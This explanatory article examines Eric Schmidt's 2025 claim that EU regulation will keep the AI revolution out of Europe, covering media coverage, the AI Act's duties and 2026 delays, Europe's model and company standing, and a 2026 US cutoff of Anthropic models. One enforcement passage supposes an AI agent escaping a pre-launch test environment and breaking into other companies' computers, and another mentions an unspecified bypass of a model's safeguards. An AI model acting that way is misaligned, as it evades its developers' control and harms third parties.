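# Eric Schmidt's claim that European regulation means the AI revolution is "not going to be invented in Europe"

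## What Schmidt said and how it was reported

On 13 February 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told BBC Radio 4 that the artificial intelligence (AI) revolution "is not going to be invented in Europe". He blamed fragmented European markets and strong regulation by the European Union (EU). Reports of his remarks, beginning with the BBC's own, tend to mention only the regulation. They also tend to omit that he said the same morning that AI should be regulated.

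Schmidt ran Google for a decade from 2001 and held senior posts there or at its parent company, Alphabet, until 2017. Since then he has invested in AI ventures and advised the US government on AI. His main theme has been the rivalry between the United States and China. He has also put money into European AI. In November 2023 he joined two French billionaires in founding kyutai, a nonprofit research lab in Paris with €300 million in funding (Patel, 2023).

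He gave the interview from Paris, where the AI Action Summit had taken place on 10 and 11 February. More than 40 heads of state and government attended, according to *At the Paris AI summit, the tech world asks* (Walt, 2025), and President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI, much of it private. Fifty-seven countries, including India and China, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, as did the EU, the Vatican and the African Union Commission, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security, as the Press Association's Freeman reported in *Former Google boss warns of ‘extreme risk’ from terrorists posed by AI*. A British minister, Alex Norris, denied that London was siding with the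 new Trump administration. The United States objected more broadly to European AI regulation, which Vice-President JD Vance told the summit could "kill a transformative industry just as it is taking off".

The main EU law on the subject is the AI Act of 2024, which *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) describes as the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI. The Act sets duties based on how risky a use of AI is and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, such as large language models. It applies in stages, the first of which had begun that same month.

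### The passage on Europe

ITPro, a news site for information technology professionals, published the longest text of what Schmidt said about Europe in *‘Europe could do it, but it's chosen not to do it’*. Schmidt told the presenter, Amol Rajan, that he had spent a decade or more trying to bring Europe "up to the bar" and that he thought well of the talent on the continent and in Britain. "They can't build big enough companies," he said. "The markets are not integrated." He attributed this partly to "just the structure of Europe", but added that Brussels, besides promising uniform markets, "also regulates in a particularly strong way".

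Schmidt then said "The result of this is" that the AI revolution, in his opinion the most important since electricity, "is not going to be invented in Europe". He called that a disservice to Europe. He added that Europe could do it, "but it's chosen not to do it, and I'm really ...".

So "this" refers back to the causes Schmidt gave. Companies stay too small because they cannot treat the EU's 27 countries and 450 million people as a single home market, and they also face heavy rules. Schmidt did not say how much of the result he attributed to each. His last sentence turns the forecast into a complaint about policy, because in his view Europe has the people but has chosen a system that wastes them.

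MLex, a news service that covers regulation, published a second account the same day. The order and most of the wording in Hersey (2025), *US, UK have ‘winning' AI regulation strategy, unlike EU*, match ITPro's, with two differences. ITPro quotes Schmidt as saying "The system doesn't work, right?", while Hersey has the milder "the system doesn't work right". The BBC does not seem to have released a transcript that would settle the wording, but this difference matters little. More importantly, Hersey's paraphrase blames EU policymakers for two separate faults, promising a uniform market without delivering it and regulating too strongly. In ITPro's quotation, Schmidt mentions the promise, but readers have to infer the failure to deliver from his earlier sentence about markets. Hersey's inference is surely right, so even the share of the blame that Schmidt assigned to Brussels was only partly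 about regulation.

The BBC's own article, *Ex-Google boss fears AI 'Bin Laden scenario'*, omits most of this. It reports Schmidt as saying that the result "of too much regulation in Europe" is that the AI revolution will go elsewhere. The article places the phrase about regulation outside Schmidt's quoted words. The phrase is the BBC's interpretation of the word "this", and it replaces the small companies, the unintegrated markets and the "partly" with a single cause. Other outlets repeated the shortened version. Saudi Gazette's *Ex-Google boss fears AI could be used by terrorists* (2025), for instance, is the BBC's article under a new headline.

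The BBC's gloss has some basis. Later in the interview Schmidt said that the Europeans, "because of Brussels, are being held behind", which blames the institutions and doesn't mention the structure of Europe. ITPro printed the full passage but introduced it by writing that regulatory barriers were holding the region back. A listener could reasonably have concluded that regulation was Schmidt's main point, but he also made a point about markets, and any test of his claim has to include it.

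The common wording "will not be invented in Europe" is also a paraphrase. It means the same as "is not going to be invented", so the change matters only inside quotation marks. Adding the AI Act is more consequential, because Schmidt does not name it or any other law in the passages that the BBC, ITPro and MLex printed. "Regulates in a particularly strong way" could just as well describe the EU's privacy law, its competition policy or its rules for online platforms, several of which he had complained about before.

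### Oversight, chips and the "winning strategy"

Schmidt spent a small part of the interview on Europe and more of it on what he called "extreme risk". He said North Korea, Iran or Russia might adopt the technology quickly enough to do real harm, and he raised the prospect of "a bad biological attack from some evil person". He called this his "Osama Bin Laden" scenario, in which one truly malicious person takes over some part of modern life and uses it against innocent people.

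Schmidt then turned to the role of governments. He argued that AI would "largely" be the work of private companies, because they have the money, the incentives and the talent. He did not expect a new Manhattan Project, the state programme that built the first atomic bomb. It was therefore important for governments to understand what the companies were doing and to "keep their eye on us". He said the industry was not asking to act without oversight, and ended the sentence with "we think it should be regulated". The BBC includes those words, his plainest statement in favour of regulation, but ITPro's quotation stops just before them. ITPro does have the full passage on Europe, which the BBC cuts down. Either article alone therefore gives a lopsided idea of his position, each in a different direction.

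Schmidt also supported some government restrictions on technology. He agreed with the controls President Joe Biden had imposed shortly before leaving office on exports of the powerful chips that run advanced AI systems, which exempted only 18 countries. He supported keeping phones out of schools and had backed proposals to ban social media for children under 16. He counted himself among those who had failed to see that the world does not work "the way us tech people think it is".

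Schmidt seems to have meant the EU when he spoke of "Europe", since he praised Britain. He credited DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014, with pioneering "much of the path to general intelligence", and said its work might be the most important thing Britain had done in five years. He also liked that the British government, as he saw it, wanted to regulate as the United States does, by consulting the industry. He thought Britain and the United States together had "a winning strategy".

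Schmidt's wish for AI to be regulated fairly is consistent with his accusation that Brussels regulates it too strongly. The oversight he described is light and applies only to the few companies whose models might help somebody build a weapon. Officials would watch these companies closely and talk to the developers. His objection to Brussels concerned rules that burden companies trying to grow, whether or not their products could ever contribute to a catastrophe. His complaint about markets even implies a need for some further EU action, since common legislation is the usual way to merge 27 sets of national rules.

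Schmidt did not say which EU rules he would repeal, or whether the oversight he wanted should be legally binding and carry penalties. The one concrete measure he endorsed, the export controls, falls more heavily on chip makers and foreign buyers than on the American companies that build models. He also invests in AI, and he referred throughout to the companies that governments ought to watch as "we" and "us". None of this shows that he is wrong about Europe, but it leaves open the less charitable reading that he favours regulation in general but dislikes most actual regulations.

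### Reception

Most newsrooms focused on terrorism. The Press Association's report was online by 06:04 that morning, according to the timestamp on LBC's *Former Google boss warns of ‘extreme risk’ from terrorists posed by AI* (2025). Freeman's story covered the biological weapons, the call for oversight and the unsigned declaration, but left out the remark about Europe. The BBC put "Bin Laden scenario" in its headline and placed the sentence on Europe well down the page. Technology sites followed suit. AI News opened with "extreme risk", BGR opened with the Bin Laden scenario, and IBTimes UK's *AI in the Wrong Hands* mentioned biological weapons in its headline.

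ITPro and MLex were the exceptions in leading with Europe, probably because their readers, who buy business software or follow regulation for a living, had more use for Schmidt's view of European regulation than for his warning about terrorists. Most of the coverage that day treated the line now associated with him as secondary.

Nobody of note seems to have replied to Schmidt's remark, and the coverage includes no response from a commissioner, member of the European Parliament or European founder. Earlier statements in the same debate can look like replies when set beside his. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the summit "We must cut red tape, and we will" on 11 February, two days before the interview. Walt's report on the summit appeared on the same day as the interview and collects opinions from founders and investors about why Europe trails, but they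 had spoken to Walt and to one another in the days before it. Some named regulation and fragmented financial rules, much as Schmidt did. Others named a shortage of capital or a dislike of risk, neither of which comes up in the published passage from Today.

### What he had said before

Schmidt had been making versions of this argument for years, but he didn't always blame the same thing. As chairman of Alphabet, he blamed competition law. While EU regulators were investigating Google, he told an audience at Stanford that "European law is biased against large companies," according to PYMNTS. He was more hopeful in an earlier appearance on Today. According to ITPro's *UK is an e-commerce superpower, Eric Schmidt says*, he said Britain had "the right regulatory environment" for building very large companies and mentioned Europe's push for a digital single market as a point in favour of starting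 one there.

By March 2021, when he was chairing the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, his tone had hardened. The news outlet POLITICO interviewed him that month, in an article that the forum user xizhimen (2021) reposted as *Ex-Google chief*. He said that Europe alone was "simply not big enough on the platform side" to compete with China, and that it would not succeed in "doing its own third way" between the Chinese and American models. The European Commission had not yet published its draft of the AI Act, so he was objecting to the strategy rather than the text.

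After the draft came out, Schmidt said at a POLITICO event in 2021 that its transparency requirements would be "very harmful to Europe", according to Techzine's *Ex-Google CEO says EU’s AI bill is a big setback for Europe*. He gave his reasons in an interview with the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington. He read the draft as barring AI from critical infrastructure unless the system could explain itself, and said, "There is no AI system today that can explain itself." Such a rule would in effect be a ban. He also criticized the consent banners that European websites show before they store cookies, which he thinks waste the time of millions of people who click yes regardless. He predicted that European technology companies would end up as "regulated regional champions" and would never run global platforms. This is the most specific case he has made against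 EU regulation, far more specific than the published passages from 2025.

At a forum at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2022, Schmidt cited CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as proof that Europe can invest heavily and patiently in science, MIT Sloan reported. He faulted Europe for not doing the same for AI. "That's a huge mistake, and it's going to hurt them," he said. In the explanation he gave Rajan three years later, he put regulation first and did not mention money.

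Schmidt also distrusted early regulation outside Europe. In May 2023 he told NBC's Meet the Press that he was wary of "any kind of premature regulation", above all from governments, because "it's always written in a restrictive way". Hetzner reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation to…* that he preferred an agreement among the leading companies to avoid a race to the bottom. Al-Sibai quotes him as saying in the same broadcast that he wanted "the current companies" to "define reasonable boundaries". He also spoke of guardrails against the worst behaviour and of international agreement on what that behaviour is. Even so, his statement that "we think it should be regulated" was friendlier to government than most of what he had said two years earlier.

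Schmidt did name the AI Act in an interview with Bloomberg Television on 7 May 2024, nine months before his BBC interview. Bloomberg's report, by Barinka, Hyde and Alba (2024), *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok*, has one sentence on the subject, reporting that he saw European regulation, including the new framework for AI, as an impediment to innovation. *Eric Schmidt on European AI regulation*, a page on the interview transcript site CEOInterviews, has his words. He said he had spent ten years trying to persuade Europe to "innovate instead of regulate", and that the AI Act was "essentially regulation not investment in the future", which made Europe "highly unlikely to be relevant". He did not mention fragmented markets or the structure of Europe in that passage. The simple claim that circulates under the date of February 2025, that EU regulation of AI will make Europe miss the AI revolution,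 is closer to what he told Bloomberg than to what he told the BBC.

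## What the AI Act requires and how it was changed

When Schmidt told Bloomberg that the AI Act made Europe "highly unlikely to be relevant", he assumed that the Act burdens European developers more than their rivals and does so early enough to matter. The law and its timetable give some support to the first assumption but very little to the second.

### How the Act reaches a developer

The Act does not regulate most invention. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model or system on the market, as well as models that serve only scientific research. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with the 2026 changes marked, shows that both exclusions remain. The exclusion for work before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions, such as trying a hiring tool on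 actual applicants. Other EU law, including privacy law, applies throughout.

The developer's main duties begin when it offers the product in the EU, for money or for free. They apply even if the company offers the model only through its own chatbot, because the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) counts that as putting the model on the market.

The developer's obligations then depend mostly on what the product is for. The Act bans some uses outright, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition at work and the indiscriminate scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The scraping ban comes closest to limiting how developers gather training data, but none of the nine bans prevents developers from training a large language model.

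High-risk systems are legal, but their providers have the heaviest duties. A system can be high-risk because its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety part of a product that already needs outside approval, as some medical devices do. The provider must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and reach a suitable level of accuracy and security. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for how the company does all this, and must assess the system against the rules before selling it. Most providers of systems on the list of sensitive uses can do that assessment themselves. Schmidt feared in 2021 that the draft would in effect ban safety systems for critical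 infrastructure, but the final law classes them as high-risk and allows them under these conditions.

A third set of duties concerns transparency. Chatbots must tell people they are talking to a machine, and systems that generate text, images or sound must mark their output as artificial. The law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The Act places no comparable duties on most other AI systems.

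The chapter on general-purpose models matters most for the "AI revolution" Schmidt had in mind. The Commission's original proposal did not contain it, but the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added it during negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline maintained by its research service. Since 2 August 2025, providers of these models have had to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

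Providers of the largest models have extra duties because the Act presumes that these models pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the threshold as more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) over the whole of training. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach that total in about 29 days. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if it has similar capabilities or impact, and it can move the threshold as the technology changes. According to another Commission explainer, the provider of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The notice is due within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or the provider learning that it will, so it can be due before launch.

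INNOQ's plain-language guide, *Article 99*, lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for false information. The higher of the two amounts applies, except to small firms, which face the lower. Under a separate rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That rule has no lower cap for small firms, although the Commission must keep the fine proportionate.

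### A lab in Paris and a lab in San Francisco

The AI Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. If a lab in Paris and a lab in San Francisco each trained a language model with twice the threshold amount of computation and sold it to customers in the EU, both would have to notify the Commission, document and evaluate the model, publish the training summary and report serious incidents. Both would face the same maximum fine rates. The American lab would also have to appoint a representative in the EU, so the French lab would not reduce its obligations under the Act by moving to California and keeping its European customers.

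So whether the law applies depends on where an AI system is marketed, not where it was invented. This is a serious problem for the simple version of Schmidt's claim, that European rules drive inventors elsewhere.

The same duties can still hurt a European company more. The San Francisco lab can launch at home, earn money, hire lawyers and come to Europe later, or never. A Paris start-up usually finds its first customers close to home, so it needs to comply from the start, with fewer people to do the work. The European Commission conceded in its 2021 impact assessment that large companies can spread the cost of learning the rules over more products and customers, and that small ones have much less money to absorb it. But it also said that most of the costs recur with every new application, which limits the advantage of size, and that small firms gain most from having one set of rules instead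 of 27.

The AI Act is relevant to Schmidt's complaint about markets because it is a single-market law. Without it, a start-up might have had to comply with separate AI laws in France and Germany. National authorities still enforce much of the Act, though, and could interpret the same rules differently.

The home-market reply is convincing for small companies that sell high-risk systems but weaker for developers of the largest models. A training run of the size described above costs well over ten million dollars in computing alone, and a company that can pay for it can probably afford lawyers too.

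### What compliance costs

The Commission's impact assessment estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 per high-risk system, assuming the system costs €170,000 to develop. The theoretical maximum was about €10,000, which the Commission cut by a third because companies would do some of the work anyway. An independent check of the system's documentation, where required, adds €3,000 to €7,500. For the whole economy, the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated a cost of €100 million to €500 million by 2025, excluding independent checks and assuming that only 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk.

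These sums leave out the largest possible cost, a new quality management system. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank that worked on the study behind the Commission's figures, estimated that such a system could cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, put the cost of one high-risk product for a small business at about €400,000, which matches the top of the setup range plus a year's maintenance. CEPS (2021) objected that only a company with no such system would pay the full amount, and that the system would also serve its later products.

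CEPS is right that €400,000 is not the typical cost per product, but a young software company may not have a quality management system yet. The Commission put the average annual value added of a small or medium-sized enterprise at €174,000, which is less than the lowest CEPS estimate for a new system. The cost could therefore be prohibitive for a start-up whose first product is high-risk, but it would be very small for a medical device maker that already has such a system.

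All of these estimates concern the 2021 draft, which had no chapter on general-purpose models, so they don't cover the costs of a lab that trains one.

### Eleven days

Schmidt spoke on 13 February 2025, 11 days after the first parts of the Act began to apply. Those parts were the general provisions and the prohibitions, according to *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from KAN, a German body for workplace safety standards. The duties for general-purpose models were almost six months away, and those for high-risk systems were at least 17 months away. No company yet had to document a language model under the Act or assess a hiring tool against it, so complying with those duties cannot explain any lag that Europe already had.

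However, companies and investors can react to a law long before it applies, and they had plenty of notice of this one. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021. The Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, and the two reached an informal deal that December, as European Sources Online records. Someone deciding in 2022 whether to fund a European company that screens job applicants had good reason to consider the draft. Csernatoni thinks other obstacles matter far more than regulation, but she writes that Europe's reputation for strict rules "deters entrepreneurs and venture capitalists before ideas even reach the drawing board".

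Some of this probably happened, but nobody could read a draft of the Act until 2021, and developers of language models had little to fear from it until lawmakers later began adding rules for them. OpenAI had already released GPT-3, the forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, in 2020. Fear of the Act may therefore have widened a gap that already existed in the years before Schmidt's interview. If a broader reputation for strictness had an effect earlier, it came from older laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

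### The retreat from the original timetable

European leaders were promising lighter rules before Schmidt complained. At the summit, Macron said Europe would simplify its regulation and had to get back in step with the rest of the world, and von der Leyen promised to cut red tape. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, promised to reduce overlapping rules. That same week, the Commission announced it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to get compensation. Csernatoni counts this among the signs of a "deregulatory turn" and asks whether Brussels was adjusting to reality or giving in to the United States.

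In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked in an open letter for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that would amend the Act and delay its high-risk rules. In the proposal, it warned that missing standards and late appointments of national authorities could raise costs and slow innovation. The standards were supposed to set out in technical detail how companies could comply, but Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

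The Omnibus became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. According to the Official Journal, where EU laws are published, the Parliament voted on 16 June, the Council approved the text on 29 June, and it was signed on 8 July and published on 24 July. The European Parliament timeline wrongly gives 29 May as the date the two institutions adopted it.

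| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | No change, but generators already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk uses on the list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk parts of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
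| Ban on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

Besides the delays, the Omnibus eases some requirements. It lets all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system, which the original Act reserved for the very smallest. Quality management is the most expensive item in the CEPS estimate. The Omnibus also softens the duty to train staff in AI and moves most of the rules for AI in machinery into that sector's safety law. In the preamble, the European Union justified the delay on the grounds that standards and authorities were late. It also admitted that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected", which supports part of Schmidt's complaint, although the burden it described came largely from uncertainty about how to comply.

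Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels only gave itself more time. Her criticism is too harsh on the relief for small firms but fair on the high-risk rules, since most of the duties remain. The extra time may not be enough either, because the first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

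Her objection can be taken further, because the Omnibus did not postpone any duties for providers of general-purpose models, the companies closest to the revolution Schmidt was talking about. If those duties were what held Europe back, the EU's main concession did not address the problem.

Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive who now invests in technology companies, criticises how that chapter came about. At a conference in Amsterdam, he called the Act a "dog's dinner" (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*). He said the Commission had proposed it before ChatGPT existed, and that lawmakers then added new parts when they should have asked whether they needed a different law. He thought the result could put European companies at a significant disadvantage. His history is accurate, but a badly assembled law can still bind French and American labs alike,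 so his claim about disadvantage depends on the home-market argument. Clegg did not oppose regulation. Like Schmidt, he said the industry could not keep policing itself, and he wanted common standards for transparency, testing and accountability.

Virkkunen defends Europe's approach by arguing that Europe and the United States are ending up with similar protections, Europe by regulating in advance and the US through court cases and hundreds of state laws. "The differences are not so big when we look at it in practice," she told Axios in September 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*. Stan's example is Meta's settlement with 51 attorneys general, which limits teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook. The settlement illustrates how American courts can produce rules, but it concerns social media, so it is weak evidence about AI models.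 Virkkunen also understates the difference in timing. A start-up has to pay to comply with advance rules before it has sold anything, whereas companies tend not to be sued until they are large.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, require access to a model to evaluate it, order providers to take corrective measures, and fine those that refuse. On 1 September it sent its first requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. A Commission spokesman said the requests mostly concerned safety and copyright.

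The exclusion for research and testing could complicate enforcement. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped a test environment before launch and broke into other companies' computers. Its developer could argue that the Act does not apply to tests of products not yet on the market. The Commission could reply that an agent operating on other companies' systems amounts to testing in real-world conditions, which the exclusion in Article 2 does not cover. A ruling would settle how much of a developer's work before launch is exempt from the Act.

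## Where Europe stands in AI since the warning

Schmidt's forecast could come true for reasons that have little to do with European regulation, so it should be tested separately from his explanation. Whether it has held up depends on what he meant by "invented." Europeans have already produced some of the main scientific ideas behind AI, but if he meant the leading models or the large companies that profit from them, he has been right so far.

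### The scientific ideas

DeepMind, which Schmidt praised in the interview, is the best counterexample to his claim. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, while Schmidt was Google's executive chairman. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In November 2020 its AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins so accurately that Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Britain had left the EU that January, but EU law, including the GDPR, still applied there until the end of the year. So European rules did not stop a London lab from doing some of the decade's most important AI research, although it did most of that research with Google's money.

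Continental Europe has examples too. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, working in Munich and Lugano, published long short-term memory, a neural network with gates that control what it stores and when it uses it, so it can connect words that are far apart in a text. It was the standard method for speech recognition and machine translation in the mid-2010s, until Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In December 2021 a group at LMU Munich and the American company Runway published latent diffusion, the image generation method that Stable Diffusion is based on. It needs far less computation than earlier diffusion models because it works on a compressed version of the picture instead of every pixel. When it was published, the GDPR had applied for three years and the Commission had proposed the AI Act.

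Schmidt would probably accept all of this, since he said the talent was there. His complaint was about what happens to it next, and DeepMind is a good example. Europeans founded the lab and did much of the science in London, but an American company owns the results.

### The leading models

Europe does much worse on models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea and two from Europe, one French and one British.

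The numbers come from the research group Epoch AI, whose staff choose the models by hand. A model can qualify because it advanced the state of the art, has historical significance or is often cited by other researchers. A different team might therefore have included a few more European models. A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it belongs to an institution based there, so a model with authors in Paris and Boston counts for both France and the United States. A difference between one model and three means little under these rules, but they can't explain a gap of 50 to 2.

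Stanford HAI's count by country probably understates what people in Europe contributed. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and develops Google's main models. Stanford HAI's tally by organisation credits DeepMind's work to Google, which had 12 notable models in 2025, but its tally by country includes only one British model, so most of Google's 12 evidently did not count as British. Even if all 12 counted as European, Europe's total would rise to 14 at most, less than half of China's.

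Counting models also gives a minor model the same weight as the best one, so quality needs a separate check. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, wrote in June that Europe had no frontier AI company apart from France's Mistral AI, whose models lagged behind American ones. The European Commission seems to agree, since its action plan of 7 July 2026 acknowledged that the most advanced capabilities are chiefly developed outside the EU, as Tech Policy Press reported. In December 2026 the strongest public models came from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers had the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Mistral, which specialises in open-weight models, did not lead in either group.

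### The companies that profit

Mistral is also Europe's best candidate for a large AI company. Three former Meta and DeepMind researchers founded it in 2023. On 8 September 2026 it announced it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. This was the largest equity round any European technology company had completed, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. A year earlier investors had valued it at €11.7 billion, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025).

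Samsung Electronics led Mistral's 2026 funding round, and the investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund co-led it. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines that had led the previous round, invested again, as did the American chip designer Nvidia and the French state investment bank Bpifrance. The Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and funds managed by BlackRock joined for the first time. Mistral plans to spend the money on research, on computing capacity to train stronger models, and on expanding its infrastructure and its sales abroad. It says it serves more than 125 large companies, including Airbus and HSBC. Customers can keep their data in house and adapt the models themselves.

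Mistral was founded two years after the Commission proposed the AI Act and reached its new valuation of roughly $25 billion three years later. That is a real success under European rules, but the American labs are far larger. In January 2026 NDTV put OpenAI's valuation at more than $500 billion and called Mistral "a minnow". Mistral's new valuation is about a twentieth of that figure, which is eight months older, and the gap is wider if OpenAI's value has risen since.

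Profits from the cloud computing and software that AI companies build on also go largely to the United States. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief* cites a study that found European customers spend €264 billion a year on cloud and software services, 83% of it with American providers. Most of that spending is unrelated to AI, but it gives American companies customers and cash they can use to sell AI in Europe, and Mistral has no comparable base.

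### Schmidt's own stakes

Schmidt is an investor in Mistral. Fortune (2023) named him among the investors in Mistral's first funding round in June 2023, when the company was a month old and raised €105 million. BNN Bloomberg (2023) listed him as an individual investor, along with the French billionaires Xavier Niel and Rodolphe Saadé. *Billionaires including Eric Schmidt plow $300 million into a non-profit* (Berthelot and Patel, 2023) reported that Niel and Saadé were also his partners in kyutai, which the three men announced five months after that round.

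Mistral's 2026 announcement lists Hillspire among the existing investors that took part in the new round. Hillspire is Schmidt's family office, a private firm that manages his wealth, according to the World Economic Forum's *Hillspire* page. Mistral does not give a date for Hillspire's first investment, and Hillspire may just hold the shares that Schmidt bought in 2023.

These investments count against the suspicion that Schmidt wants Europe to fail or thinks nothing good can come of it, but they don't contradict his forecast. An early investor can make a lot of money from a company that never leads its field, and nobody expects a return from a nonprofit lab. Apart from any concern for Europe, his stake in Mistral also gives him a reason to want lighter rules for AI developers and more European spending on open models, because Mistral would gain from both. He also invested in Anthropic's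 first large funding round in 2021. With money on both sides of the Atlantic, he benefits from most policies that favour AI companies, but not obviously from talking Europe down.

### From rules to investment

In the BBC interview, as ITPro quoted it, Schmidt blamed markets and regulation and did not mention a lack of money, but money became his main theme over the following year.

On 8 October 2025 Schmidt spoke in London at the Sifted Summit, a conference for start-ups. Coulter (2025) reported in *Ex-Google CEO tells UK founders* that Schmidt blamed chronic underinvestment and complex regulation for Europe's weakness in AI. He also urged founders not to sell their companies too early: "Please don't sell for $100m. Please wait for $10bn." Foreign buyers had recently acquired several European AI companies, including Finland's Silo AI, which the American chip maker AMD bought for $665 million.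 Schmidt's advice is sensible but a little awkward coming from him, because he was Google's chairman when it bought DeepMind for well under $1 billion. He repeated that Europe did not have a "people problem" and said it lacked a way for those people to organise "that is capitalistic".

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Schmidt said that "Unless Europe is willing to spend lots of money for European models", it would end up using Chinese ones. He reasoned that American companies were mostly moving to closed models, which customers have to license, while Chinese companies were giving theirs away. He also wanted Europe to deal with its high energy prices. Slashdot's *Europe Must Invest in Open Source AI or Cede To China* (2026) reproduces the opening of Bloomberg's report on his remarks, and the quoted remarks do not mention regulation.

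In a more detailed LinkedIn post from around the same time, Schmidt called for large and immediate investment in computing infrastructure and open-source models, as well as cheaper energy and huge data centres, according to Capacity's *Ex-Google CEO warns Europe risks AI dependence on US and China* (2026). He compared talent without hardware and affordable energy to "a high-performance engine without fuel". He mentioned regulation near the end, telling Europe "to stop regulating the present and start investing in the future".

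Schmidt's emphasis moved a long way, but he never withdrew his criticism of the rules, and his later arguments were not entirely new. As early as 2022, he had faulted Europe for not investing in AI. During the Paris summit, in the same week as the BBC interview, he warned the *Financial Times* that China would take the lead if the West neglected open-source AI, according to Benzinga's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns If West Doesn't Get Its Act Together*. The BBC interview therefore covers only part of what he thought, even in February 2025.

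Schmidt's forecast changed too. In 2025 he said flatly that the revolution was not going to be invented in Europe. By 2026 he warned that Europe would depend on other countries' models unless it paid for its own. The later claim is more useful because it includes a way for Europe to avoid that outcome. His worry about Chinese models needs qualifying, though, because nobody in China can switch off an open-weight model once a European company has downloaded it. The company might not get the next version, and it can't easily check the model for hidden biases, but this is a milder form of dependence than renting a closed model over the internet.

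### The June 2026 cutoff

On 12 June 2026, five months after Davos, Europeans experienced the stronger form of dependence when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company disabled both models for all customers, Americans included, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. The government cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it argued that other public models could already do what the bypass made possible.

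The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing the controls.

The cutoff lasted less than three weeks, but it changed the European debate. Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, reported a European Commission spokesman as saying that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch". Britain lost access too, although Schmidt had credited it and the United States with a shared "winning strategy". In the same interview, he had supported American export controls on chips.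 In 2026 Washington used an export control to cut off access to AI models.

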